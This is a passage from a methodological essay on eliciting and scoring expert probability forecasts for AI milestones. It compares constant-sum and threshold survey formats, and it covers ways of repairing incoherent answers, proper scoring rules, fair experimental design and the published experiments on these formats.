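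Suppose a survey adds a fourth threshold, the end of 2045, and an expert answers 20, 45, 40 and 70%, which again implies −5% for 2036–2040. The usual repair is to pool the two out-of-order answers by replacing both with their average, 42.5%.

| End of | Original answer | Implied bin | Pooled answer | Implied bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2035 | 45% | 25% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
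| 2040 | 40% | −5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 2045 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 27.5% |
| After 2045 or never | | 30% | | 30% |

Statisticians call this method isotonic regression. It finds the non-decreasing set of answers with the smallest total squared change from the original answers. Moving both answers by 2.5 points gives a total squared change of 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, whereas moving only one by 5 points gives 25.

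Sometimes one pooling step has to be followed by another. If the answers are 20, 45, 40 and 30%, pooling the second and third gives 42.5%, which is still higher than the last answer. The analyst then pools the last three answers and gives each of those dates their average, 38.3%. In general, every answer in a pooled block gets the block's average, a rule that also appears in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026).

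Isotonic regression is better known as a way to adjust a computer model's predicted probabilities using data on what happened. In that setting, *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) points out that the method preserves the order of the predictions but can create ties. When two adjacent thresholds tie, the bin between them gets 0%. The expert in the table almost certainly doesn't believe that arrival in 2036–2040 is impossible, so an analyst shouldn't report that 0% as the expert's opinion.

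Pooling never makes the total Brier score across the thresholds worse than that of the original incoherent answers, no matter when the milestone arrives. But the pooled answers can still be far from what the expert meant. The expert who misread the deadlines as periods entered 30, 25 and 15%, and pooling turns all three answers into 23.3%. If the analyst had asked, the expert could have explained the mistake, and the answer for 2040 would have been 70%.

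### Rescaling exclusive outcomes

The simplest way to make separate answers about mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 100% is to divide each answer by the total, as the "Auto-sum" button on Metaculus does. The physicians' averages of 14, 26, 55 and 69% become 8.5, 15.9, 33.5 and 42.1%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so lowering them at least moves them in the right direction.

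Another method replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, using the same squared distance as pooling. If the answers are 20, 30, 40 and 30%, they total 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each gives the nearest set, 15, 25, 35 and 25%. Dividing each answer by 1.2 instead gives 16.7, 25, 33.3 and 25%. These results are close, but the two methods can differ a lot for unlikely outcomes. With answers of 2, 40, 40 and 38%, division gives the first outcome 1.7%. Subtracting 5 points would make it negative, so the nearest coherent set gives it 0%, which treats an outcome the expert thought unlikely as impossible.

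An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts measured how much such corrections help. The analysts read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 characteristics was within each tribe, and which of the 12 the man had. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31%, treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe.

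Half of the analysts, chosen at random, used a standard intelligence technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Their answers totalled 177% on average, against 154% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The analysts also judged whether the man came from a friendly or hostile tribe. Those two answers totalled 95% in the first group and 98% in the second, which again matches support theory.

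The researchers then moved each analyst's four answers to the nearest set that totalled 100%. The average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each answer by the analyst's total would have reduced it slightly more, to 13 points. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points. Giving more coherent analysts more weight in the average didn't help, although it had in some earlier studies of general knowledge.

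These gains are large, but they don't show that the correction uncovered hidden knowledge. When the researchers generated random answers, the same correction cut the error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion. Much of the benefit came from scaling down totals that far exceeded 100%. An analyst who ignored the evidence and entered 25% for each tribe would have had an error of 13.5 points, and one who copied the tribes' population shares would have had an error of 9.5. The experiment supports rescaling in a survey with badly inflated totals, but it used a single case with exclusive outcomes and did not test the pooling of threshold answers.

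### Warning, repairing or excluding

Researchers who find incoherent answers can warn respondents and let them revise, repair the answers themselves, or exclude the answers. A 2026 survey about the economic effects of AI combined warnings and revision with exclusion. It asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about quantities such as economic growth in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and an overall forecast that allowed for all three. These were quantile questions, so the researchers checked whether the medians were consistent instead of looking for falling threshold answers.

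The researchers used seven checks, many of which a reasonable forecast could fail. For example, one flagged people who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of the sample expected. The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers had failed a check, explained the problem and invited them to reconsider, but told them they could keep any answer that reflected their real beliefs. Those who spent a lot of time on this could receive an extra $50. The researchers did not invite members of the public to reconsider.

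The researchers excluded forecasts for only one kind of error. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, a person's overall median must fall within the range of their three scenario medians. Someone who forecasts growth of 2, 2.5 and 4% in the scenarios can't coherently forecast 5% overall. If this error remained, the researchers dropped the respondent's forecasts for that outcome but kept their answers about other outcomes. The table shows how many people remained in the charts for two outcomes, after leaving out anyone without a usable forecast for both years.

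| Group | All respondents | Remaining for economic growth | Remaining for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 (7% lost) | 60 (13% lost) |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 (10% lost) | 47 (10% lost) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 (8% lost) | 34 (11% lost) |
| General public | 401 | 261 (35% lost) | 226 (44% lost) |

The public's much greater losses may reflect less skill, less care or the lack of a second chance. The survey can't separate these explanations because all the experts were offered a second chance.

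Revision and exclusion together made little difference to the experts' overall forecasts. The economists' median forecast of growth in 2030 under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their forecasts without a scenario stayed at 2.5% for both years. The AI experts' median for labour force participation in 2050, also under rapid progress, fell from 55% to 54%. These small changes are reassuring for this survey, but removing a few people usually has little effect on a median. The tails of a distribution could change more, because a small group can hold most of the probability there.

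Excluding people who give incoherent answers also changes whose opinions the survey reports. Superforecasters tend to be more coherent than other forecasters, even on unrelated problems, so the remaining group may be more skilled. That helps if the goal is the most accurate forecast, but it is a drawback if the goal is to describe what AI researchers as a whole believe.

An attention check is a much weaker filter than a coherence check. Dreksler and colleagues screened out 12 of 838 members of the public (1.4%) for failing an attention check, but a person can pass one and still give a lower probability for 2100 than for 2034. The survey's averages are coherent in one respect. On average, AI researchers gave a 61% probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100 and 29% that one never would, which leaves 10% for later dates. The public's averages left about 5%.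 But averages can be coherent even when many individuals' answers are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a continuous probability distribution to each respondent's answers. No such distribution can match answers that fall from one threshold to the next, so anyone fitting one has to revise, repair or exclude those answers, even if that choice is built into the fitting software.

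For a small panel of experts, it makes the most sense to warn respondents about inconsistent answers before correcting them. Only the expert knows whether 20, 45 and 40% was a typing error, a misreading or a change of mind, and each calls for a different correction. But a busy respondent can clear the warning by changing 40 to 45 without further thought. The warning also draws attention to the bins, which the threshold format doesn't otherwise show, and so makes the task more like a constant-sum question. Researchers who want to compare the two formats should therefore save the answers from both before and after the warning.

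## How to compare accuracy fairly between formats

If experts give different answers in the two formats, comparing the accuracy of those answers requires a measure that applies equally to both. Forecasters use scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Lower scores are better for the rules below unless otherwise noted.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The Brier score for one event is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

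A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and a report of 65% has a worse one, 0.2425. In general, for a belief *q* and a report *p*:

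expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report matches the belief.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for honestly reporting 60%, 0.47 for reporting 65% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against an equivalent rule, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher is better. Under either version, a survey format that pushed people to exaggerate could look more accurate than one that drew out their real beliefs.

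For several bins, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors, with *y* equal to 1 for the bin that occurs and 0 for the rest. Forecasters still get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe for each bin.

The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the bin that occurs. For beliefs *q*ⱼ and reports *p*ⱼ, the expected score is −Σ *q*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ, which is lowest when the reports match the beliefs. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.673 if they report 60% and 0.678 if they report 65%. The score is infinite if the forecaster gave 0% to the bin that occurs.

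The ranked probability score is for bins that have an order, such as dates. It compares the cumulative probability *F*ₖ at each boundary with *O*ₖ, which is 1 if the milestone has arrived by that boundary and 0 if it hasn't. Since *O*ₖ is also the outcome of the threshold question for that date, the link between the two formats takes one line to prove:

ranked probability score = Σ (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ − *O*ₖ)² = Σ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)² = sum of the threshold Brier scores

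The score adds up one term for each boundary between bins. Forecasters get their best expected score on each term, and so on the total, by reporting the cumulative probability they actually believe. A researcher can therefore convert the constant-sum answers to cumulative probabilities by taking running totals, then score both formats on the same events.

Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 20%, 45% and 70% that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040, and it arrives in 2038, in the third bin.

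| Threshold | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| By the end of 2035 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| By the end of 2040 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Total (ranked probability score) | | | 0.3325 |

The same forecast has bins of 20, 25, 25 and 30%. Its multi-bin Brier score is 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.5625 + 0.09 = 0.755, and its logarithmic score is −ln 0.25, or about 1.386.

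Proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. These are the scores of three forecasts when the milestone arrives in the third bin:

| Bins | Multi-bin Brier score | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 25, 25, 30% | 0.755 | 1.386 | 0.3325 |
| 5, 40, 25, 30% | 0.815 | 1.386 | 0.295 |
| 40, 5, 25, 30% | 0.815 | 1.386 | 0.4525 |

The first forecast is best by the multi-bin Brier score, the second is best by the ranked probability score, and all three tie on the logarithmic score. Only the ranked probability score separates the second and third forecasts, because it rewards probability placed close to the correct bin, and 2031–2035 is closer to the truth than "by the end of 2030". Good Judgment Open uses a separate rule for ordered options for this reason. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast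 evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

The ranked probability score has a practical advantage for comparing the two formats, because a researcher can add up the threshold Brier scores even when a respondent gives a later date a lower probability than an earlier one. The logarithmic score for bins is undefined in that case, because the bin between the two dates has a negative probability, which has no logarithm.

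### How separate rules create a false difference

Suppose the expert gives the same forecast in both formats. The multi-bin Brier score for the bins is 0.755, but the average of the three threshold Brier scores is 0.111. The same forecast therefore seems almost seven times as accurate in the threshold format.

Two Brier scores may not be comparable if they were calculated with different formulas. Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there, but 0.09 where only the error for "yes" is counted.

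The number of bins also affects the score. Someone who splits 100% equally among the bins gets a multi-bin Brier score of 0.75 with four bins and 0.9 with ten, whatever the outcome. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses a version of the ranked probability score divided by the number of boundaries. This stops a question with nine boundaries from counting three times as much as a question with three.

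But averaging doesn't make the comparison fair if the formats use different dates. Suppose the threshold survey also asks about the end of 2027, and the expert gives a 1% chance that the milestone arrives by then, which it doesn't. That easy question scores 0.0001 and lowers the average from 0.111 to 0.083, so the format looks more accurate even though the other forecasts haven't changed.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* has a version of this problem. It compared bins with quantile questions, but used a ranked probability score for the bins and a different rule for the quantiles. In simulations of forecasters with known skill, it took fewer quantile questions than bin questions to reveal that skill. According to the preprint's abstract, quirks in the bins' scores drove the difference. For example, those scores fell within a narrow range when the outcome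 was close to what forecasters expected. So a format can seem to reveal skill better partly because of its scoring rule.

### What the coherence theorem proves

Coherence is an argument for the constant-sum question, but it may not settle the matter. In 1974, Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better total Brier score whatever happens. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), he used the absence of such a better-scoring set as one definition of coherence, and the other was that no combination of bets at the stated probabilities guarantees a loss.

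Predd and colleagues proved the result for every continuous proper rule that scores each event separately and adds up the scores. They also proved the converse, that no other forecast can score at least as well as a coherent one in every case. Later work extended the theorem to rules that don't add up separate scores for each event, as Pruss (2021) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*.

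The theorem applies to pooling, which repairs falling threshold answers by averaging the ones that are out of order. For example, it changes answers of 20, 45 and 40% to 20, 42.5 and 42.5%.

| Milestone arrives | Total Brier score, original answers | Total Brier score, pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 1.3025 | 1.30125 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.7025 | 0.70125 |
| 2036–2040 | 0.6025 | 0.55125 |
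| After 2040 or never | 0.4025 | 0.40125 |

We can prove this geometrically by treating the three answers as the coordinates of a point. The only possible outcomes are (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these four points, so they fill the tetrahedron with those points as its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the tetrahedron, and moving it to the nearest point of the tetrahedron brings it closer to all four corners.

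Pooling the answers improves the Brier score by at least the squared distance they move, which here is only 0.00125. The gain is much larger if the milestone arrives in 2036–2040, a period to which the original answers gave a negative probability. But the pooled answers still give that period 0%, so a logarithmic score for the bins would be infinite if the milestone arrived then, which is also when the Brier score improves most.

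The theorem's guarantee applies only to a particular correction of the answers an expert has already given. It doesn't imply that coherent people forecast better than incoherent people. For example, an expert who answers 60, 80 and 90% is coherent, but scores worse than the incoherent answers above if the milestone arrives in 2036–2040 (1.01 compared with 0.6025).

The theorem also doesn't show that forcing coherence during the survey helps, because the constraint may also change the beliefs people report. Suppose the expert who answered 20, 45 and 40% would have put 25% in each of the four bins, partly because of the pull towards an equal split. The cumulative probabilities would then be 25, 50 and 75%. If the milestone arrives in 2036–2040, these score 0.375 and beat the pooled answers' 0.55125. If it arrives later or never, they score 0.875 and lose to the pooled answers' 0.40125. Both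 sets are coherent, so the theorem can't be used to tell which is better.

An analyst can also get the guaranteed gain by repairing threshold answers after the survey. Constant-sum answers have to be more accurate than these repaired answers to show that the required total improves people's judgment.

### The design of a fair experiment

A sound experiment would randomly assign experts to constant-sum or threshold questions about the same milestones, with the same definitions, background information and time limit. The constant-sum bins would end on the dates used in the threshold questions, and the last bin would include the possibility that the milestone never happens. Both groups would enter their answers in a similar way, for example by typing numbers, because using a slider can itself change a forecast.

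It would compare three sets of answers:

- the constant-sum answers, converted to cumulative probabilities
- the threshold answers exactly as the experts gave them
- the same threshold answers after an automatic repair

The third arm needs no extra experts because the analyst can create it by repairing a copy of the threshold answers. The repair can't worsen the total Brier score, so the informative comparison is between the first and third arms. If constant-sum answers beat the raw threshold answers but not the repaired ones, their advantage may come only from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 100%.

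Dropping everyone whose threshold answers fall when they should rise would undermine the random assignment, because it would remove confused people from one group but not the other. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone and follow rules set in advance for blank answers and totals other than 100%. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* likewise argues that platforms should commit to a consistent method before comparing track records.

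Scoring only the threshold questions whose deadlines have passed avoids a bias in the scores. Suppose the questions ask whether a system will appear by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040. If it appears in 2029, all three resolve "yes" at once, but if it hasn't appeared by the end of 2030, only the first resolves. A researcher who scored every resolved question at that point would score the 2035 and 2040 answers only in cases where they came true, which rewards high probabilities even when respondents don't believe them.

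*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) offers another solution, a version of the ranked probability score for events that haven't happened when observation ends. It weights the possible outcomes by the chance that the event will happen by each later threshold. The score is proper if those weights are correct, but nobody knows the correct weights for an AI milestone.

Finally, the analyst has to calculate uncertainty across questions as well as people. One way is to randomly resample both many times and see how much the difference in accuracy between formats varies. Resampling only the people shows how the result might have changed with other experts, but not with other milestones or if the same milestones had turned out differently.

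### How many questions a test needs

Take the difference between the formats' average threshold Brier scores on each question. Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent comparisons needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.01² ≈ 3,100

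The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 780 comparisons, and detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 12,500.

A difference of 0.01 in Brier score is large enough to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters score 70.6% and the best language models 67.9% on an index defined as 1 minus the square root of the Brier score. Those figures imply Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103, so lowering the models' Brier score by 0.01 would close more than half of the gap.

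The assumed standard deviation of 0.2 may be too high or too low. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI forecasting system on the same 500 questions. The version that first researched smaller subquestions scored better, at 0.132 against 0.141. It also scored better in 94.4% of resampled sets of questions, so even 500 questions left some doubt about which version was better. If the resampled differences roughly followed a bell curve, the standard deviation of the paired differences was about 0.13, and detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,300 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* likewise says that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

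Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because everyone who answers a question shares its outcome. Suppose 1,000 experts in each group judge whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2035. The constant-sum group's answers all imply 50%, and everyone in the threshold group answers 45%. The constant-sum group's Brier score will be better by 0.0525 if the milestone arrives and worse by 0.0475 if it doesn't, and those margins would be the same with a million experts in each group.

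If the true chance is 50%, the constant-sum group's average advantage over many such questions is 0.0025, and the standard deviation is 0.05. The standard deviation is again 20 times the average advantage, so this test would also need about 3,100 independent questions.

In less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the effective number of comparisons from *N* people on one question as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their score differences. If ρ is only 0.1, 1,000 people are equivalent to about 10 independent comparisons, and adding more people cannot raise this above 10.

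Repeated forecasts have the same limitation. Merkle and Hartman analysed 8,968 daily forecasts from each of four systems in a US intelligence forecasting tournament, but those forecasts covered only 76 questions. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* had 1,147 respondents but only 30 outcomes, from five sets of six questions.

Three thresholds for one milestone aren't three independent comparisons, because the milestone's arrival date determines the outcome of all three. Even different AI milestones may depend on the same breakthrough, shortage of computer chips or change in regulation. If progress is unexpectedly fast, the format that produced earlier dates could score better on dozens of milestones at once, but the researcher would have learned little beyond the fact that progress was fast.

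## What experiments have measured

No published study appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to constant-sum or threshold questions about the same events and compared their scores after the events resolved. The difference in accuracy between the two formats is therefore not yet known, for AI milestones or anything else.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts would be a natural place to compare constant-sum and threshold questions, but no results of such a comparison seem to be public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. In November 2025, one of the panel's researchers said in an online discussion that the surveys included tests of framing and of how panelists enter their answers, and that the institute would share more about them later. The researcher didn't say whether the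 tests included these two formats.

The remaining evidence comes from experiments that tested similar formats, or that compared one of the two with something else.

### Twelve bins against two thresholds

The closest experiment used hypothetical local elections. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, recruited about 3,600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 100 election results at about two per second, then answered questions about the vote share "party A" would receive. The researchers had drawn the results from a distribution they chose, so they could compare the answers with a correct distribution without waiting for a real outcome.

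They randomly assigned each person to one of five formats. One was a constant-sum question, and two relied mainly on threshold questions:

- **Bins and Balls:** place 100 balls in 12 bins, each five percentage points wide, covering vote shares from 25 to 85%.
- **Wide interval:** give the most likely vote share, the chance that it is less than 40%, and the chance that it is more than 60%.
- **Narrow interval:** the same three questions, but with thresholds of 45 and 55%.

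An expert who answers 10% for "less than 40%" and 15% for "more than 60%" has given cumulative probabilities of 10% at the lower threshold and 85% at the upper one.

Leemann and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each group's answers and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution. The divergence is zero if the two match. Otherwise it is how much worse the fitted curve's logarithmic score would be than the correct curve's, on average, over many elections. The same measure applies to every format, so this comparison avoids the problem of separate scoring rules.

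The correct distribution was either symmetric around 50% or asymmetric with a mean of 67%, and had either a small or a large spread.

| Correct distribution | Bins and Balls | Wide interval | Narrow interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, small spread | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Symmetric, large spread | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric, small spread | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric, large spread | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
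| Total (before rounding) | 0.91 | 1.31 | 1.48 |

The constant-sum question, Bins and Balls, did better than both threshold versions in three of the four conditions. In the other, shown in the third row, the wide thresholds did much better. But the table covers only the roughly 60% of participants who passed two attention checks. When Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2020) included everyone in an online appendix, the wide version's divergence in the third row rose from 0.11 to 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.54 for Bins and Balls, which then did best in all four conditions.

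The groups in the table had between 48 and 133 people, and Leemann and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the differences between formats. They did test each fitted curve against the correct one, and the curves from all three formats differed significantly from it in every condition.

The formats also produced different kinds of error. The published parameters of the fitted curves imply the following means, with standard deviations in brackets, all in percentage points of the vote.

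| Correct distribution | Bins and Balls | Wide interval | Narrow interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 (4.5) | 50.2 (5.9) | 50.3 (10.4) | 50.9 (8.3) |
| 50.0 (6.4) | 50.1 (9.4) | 51.2 (11.8) | 50.4 (11.8) |
| 66.7 (4.9) | 60.2 (7.2) | 65.7 (7.1) | 66.7 (12.1) |
| 66.7 (7.0) | 61.6 (10.4) | 65.2 (15.6) | 63.7 (15.0) |

The threshold versions got the mean roughly right, partly because they also asked people for the most likely vote share, which the Bins and Balls version didn't. The spreads from the threshold versions were 1.4 to 2.5 times too wide, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times for Bins and Balls.

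The first row shows how the threshold answers produced such wide curves. The correct chance of a vote share below 40% was about 1%. The curve fitted to the wide thresholds puts about 17% there, and the Bins and Balls curve puts about 4%. A person whose answer should be 1% has much more room to err upward than downward, so even random mistakes will raise the average. In Bins and Balls, every ball in an unlikely bin has to come from another bin, which may keep these mistakes smaller. Leemann and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

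The Bins and Balls group erred most on the asymmetric distributions, where the mean was five or six points too low. People seem to have leaned towards an even race between two parties, whatever the bins were. Partition dependence would explain some of the error, because an equal split over bins from 25 to 85% has a mean of 55%, but it would also have raised the mean when the correct answer was 50%, and that didn't happen.

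This experiment favours the constant-sum question, but it was a flawed test of the two formats. The constant-sum group gave far more detail because they filled in 12 bins, while the others answered questions about only two thresholds. A fair comparison would have asked the others about all 11 boundaries between the bins. The thresholds were also badly placed for the asymmetric distributions, where a vote share below 40% was practically impossible, so the question about it could reveal little. Participants also didn't have to forecast anything, because all the relevant evidence had just appeared on the screen.

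### Letting respondents choose the thresholds

The format that did best in the same experiment also used threshold questions. Leemann and colleagues call it the Manski question, after the economist Charles Manski, who has long argued for asking people about percent chances. Respondents first give the most likely vote share and the lower and upper ends of a likely range. They then give the probability that the result will be below the lower end and the probability that it will be above the upper end.

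Those last two questions have the same wording as the threshold questions in the interval versions, except that the respondent supplies the numbers. Someone who gives a likely range of 58 to 74% has to judge the chances of less than 58% and of more than 74%.

The total divergence was 0.28 for the Manski question (self-chosen thresholds), 0.91 for Bins and Balls (constant-sum), and at least 1.31 for fixed thresholds. The gap between self-chosen and fixed thresholds was more than twice the gap between fixed thresholds and the constant-sum question, so where the thresholds lie may matter more than whether answers must total 100%.

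Some of that gap could come from the analysis. When Leemann and colleagues fitted a curve to the Manski answers, they treated the stated probabilities as exact and the ends of the range as imprecise. For the interval versions, they treated the probabilities as imprecise. This choice matters because the wide spreads in the table come mostly from errors in those probabilities.

An AI survey could use the same idea by asking experts for an early and a late plausible date for a milestone, then for the chance that it arrives before the early date and the chance that it arrives after the late one. But each expert would then be answering about different dates, so researchers would have to fit a curve to each person's answers before they could average the probabilities or score everyone on the same events.

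Leemann and colleagues also asked 500 people, divided among the five formats, about a real event, Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in the 2020 US presidential election. The standard deviation of the fitted curve was 17.9 points for the wide thresholds, 16.3 for the narrow ones, 13.1 for Bins and Balls and 5.4 for the Manski question, almost the same order as in the main experiment. They considered the first three curves much too wide to be useful, given how little vote shares vary in US presidential elections.

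Trump went on to receive 46.8% of the vote. The means were 49% for the wide thresholds, 47% for the narrow ones, 42% for Bins and Balls and 48% for the Manski question, so the constant-sum question, Bins and Balls, was furthest from the result. This is only one resolved forecast, and a different election result could have reversed the order.

### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

The election experiment also included a quantile question, which fixes the probabilities and asks for the values. Two other experiments each compared quantile questions with just one of the two formats, and their results don't combine into a ranking of all three.

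The comparison for threshold questions comes from an experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008). One method fixed a probability, shown by the size of a coloured sector on a wheel. Participants compared the chance of landing on that sector with statements about an uncertain quantity until they found the matching value. The other method fixed a value and used comparisons to find the cumulative probability at that value. A threshold question elicits the same probability, although a survey respondent would normally type it in.

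Abbas and colleagues found that the fixed-value method had a slight but consistent advantage in monotonicity, accuracy and precision. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) had to choose a format for interviews with eight experts on the US steel industry. They noted that the findings of Abbas and colleagues on accuracy contradict earlier work by Murphy and Winkler, and they considered the question unsettled. They still recommended fixed intervals where possible, because participants find them easier and industry experts may not know what a quantile is.

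They make an exception for quantities with no natural upper limit, where they suggest asking the expert for an upper limit before drawing the intervals, or using quantiles. The arrival date of an AI milestone has no upper limit either, so the last bin in a constant-sum question has to be open-ended.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues, reports an experiment that used constant-sum questions. The researchers recruited 1,147 people online and gave them five forecasting surveys. One question asked what the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble would be on May 31, 2024. In the constant-sum version, participants divided 100% among five bins, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the quantile version, they gave the rates that matched five cumulative probabilities.

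Zhu and colleagues compared how well each format identifies good forecasters. Quantile questions did better on all three measures.

The first was Cronbach's α, which measures whether people who score well on some questions in a set also score well on the others. A value near 1 means they do, and a value near 0 means the scores look like luck. Each set had six questions. Across the five sets and two surveys, α ranged from .06 to .56 for the bins and from .54 to .76 for the quantiles.

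The average was about .36 for the bins and .67 for the quantiles. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates how α would change if a set had *k* times as many similar questions:

new α = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

To reach .70, a common minimum for a test, a researcher would need about 25 questions with bins but only 7 with quantiles.

The second measure, the correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last, was .26 for the bins and .58 for the quantiles. Accuracy in the first survey therefore explained about 7% and 34% of the variation in accuracy in the last, respectively. The last survey used the same two sets of questions as the first but swapped their formats, so each correlation compares a person's scores on two different sets.

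For the third measure, Zhu and colleagues used accuracy in the three middle surveys to predict accuracy in the first and last. Accuracy in the middle surveys explained 17% of the variation with bins and 66% with quantiles. A conference poster described five sets of six questions, while a later abstract for *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports 36 questions, but the conclusions are the same.

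We can't tell from these numbers which format is more accurate. Suppose everyone's average error in one format is 10 points, apart from luck. In another, half the forecasters are always off by 20 points and the other half by 40. Only the second format separates good forecasters from bad ones, and it does so perfectly, but everyone is more accurate in the first.

Consistent misunderstanding can make a format look more reliable, because anyone who makes the same mistake in every survey will score badly every time, which raises the correlation between surveys. Some participants entered their five quantiles in reverse order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues noticed these errors more often with quantile questions than with bins, so the errors may account for some of the difference.

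The rest may have more to do with scoring than with judgment. In simulations, when the outcome was far from what most people expected, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on unlikely bins could get a perfect score. A few such lucky scores would weaken the link between skill and measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues didn't include threshold questions, but these might have the same problem, since the ranked probability score for bins is the sum of the threshold Brier scores.

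Their results are more useful to a survey that wants to give extra weight to its best forecasters than to one that only wants an accurate average. But even the first kind of survey may have to wait decades to learn who was right about distant milestones, whereas six questions a month about exchange rates and similar quantities resolve quickly.

### Considering every outcome

Some of the best-known evidence for constant-sum questions comes from research on overprecision, the tendency to be too sure of a narrow range. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, usually far fewer than 90% of those ranges do.

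Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each one. They calculated a 90% range from those probabilities. In three experiments, these ranges contained the right answer more often than ranges people gave directly. This held when the researchers changed the overall range or the width of the intervals.

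People who had filled in all the intervals also gave better ranges when they later answered in the ordinary way. This suggests that the exercise made them think of outcomes they would otherwise have missed, as supporters of constant-sum questions hope it will.

But the comparison was with a direct request for a range, a kind of quantile question. Threshold questions don't start with a range either. An expert who gives the chance of arrival by 2030, 2035 and 2040 must also consider early and late dates, so constant-sum and threshold questions might share much of the benefit.

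A format that spreads probability more widely helps when people are overprecise but reduces accuracy when they are already too unsure. In the election experiment, the fixed thresholds and Bins and Balls both gave curves that were too wide, so making people even less certain would have lowered their accuracy.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, showed people a rapid series of numbers. They asked some people to reconstruct the whole distribution by placing balls in bins, and asked others directly for statistics such as the mean and particular quantiles. The same statistics calculated from the balls were much more accurate than the direct answers.

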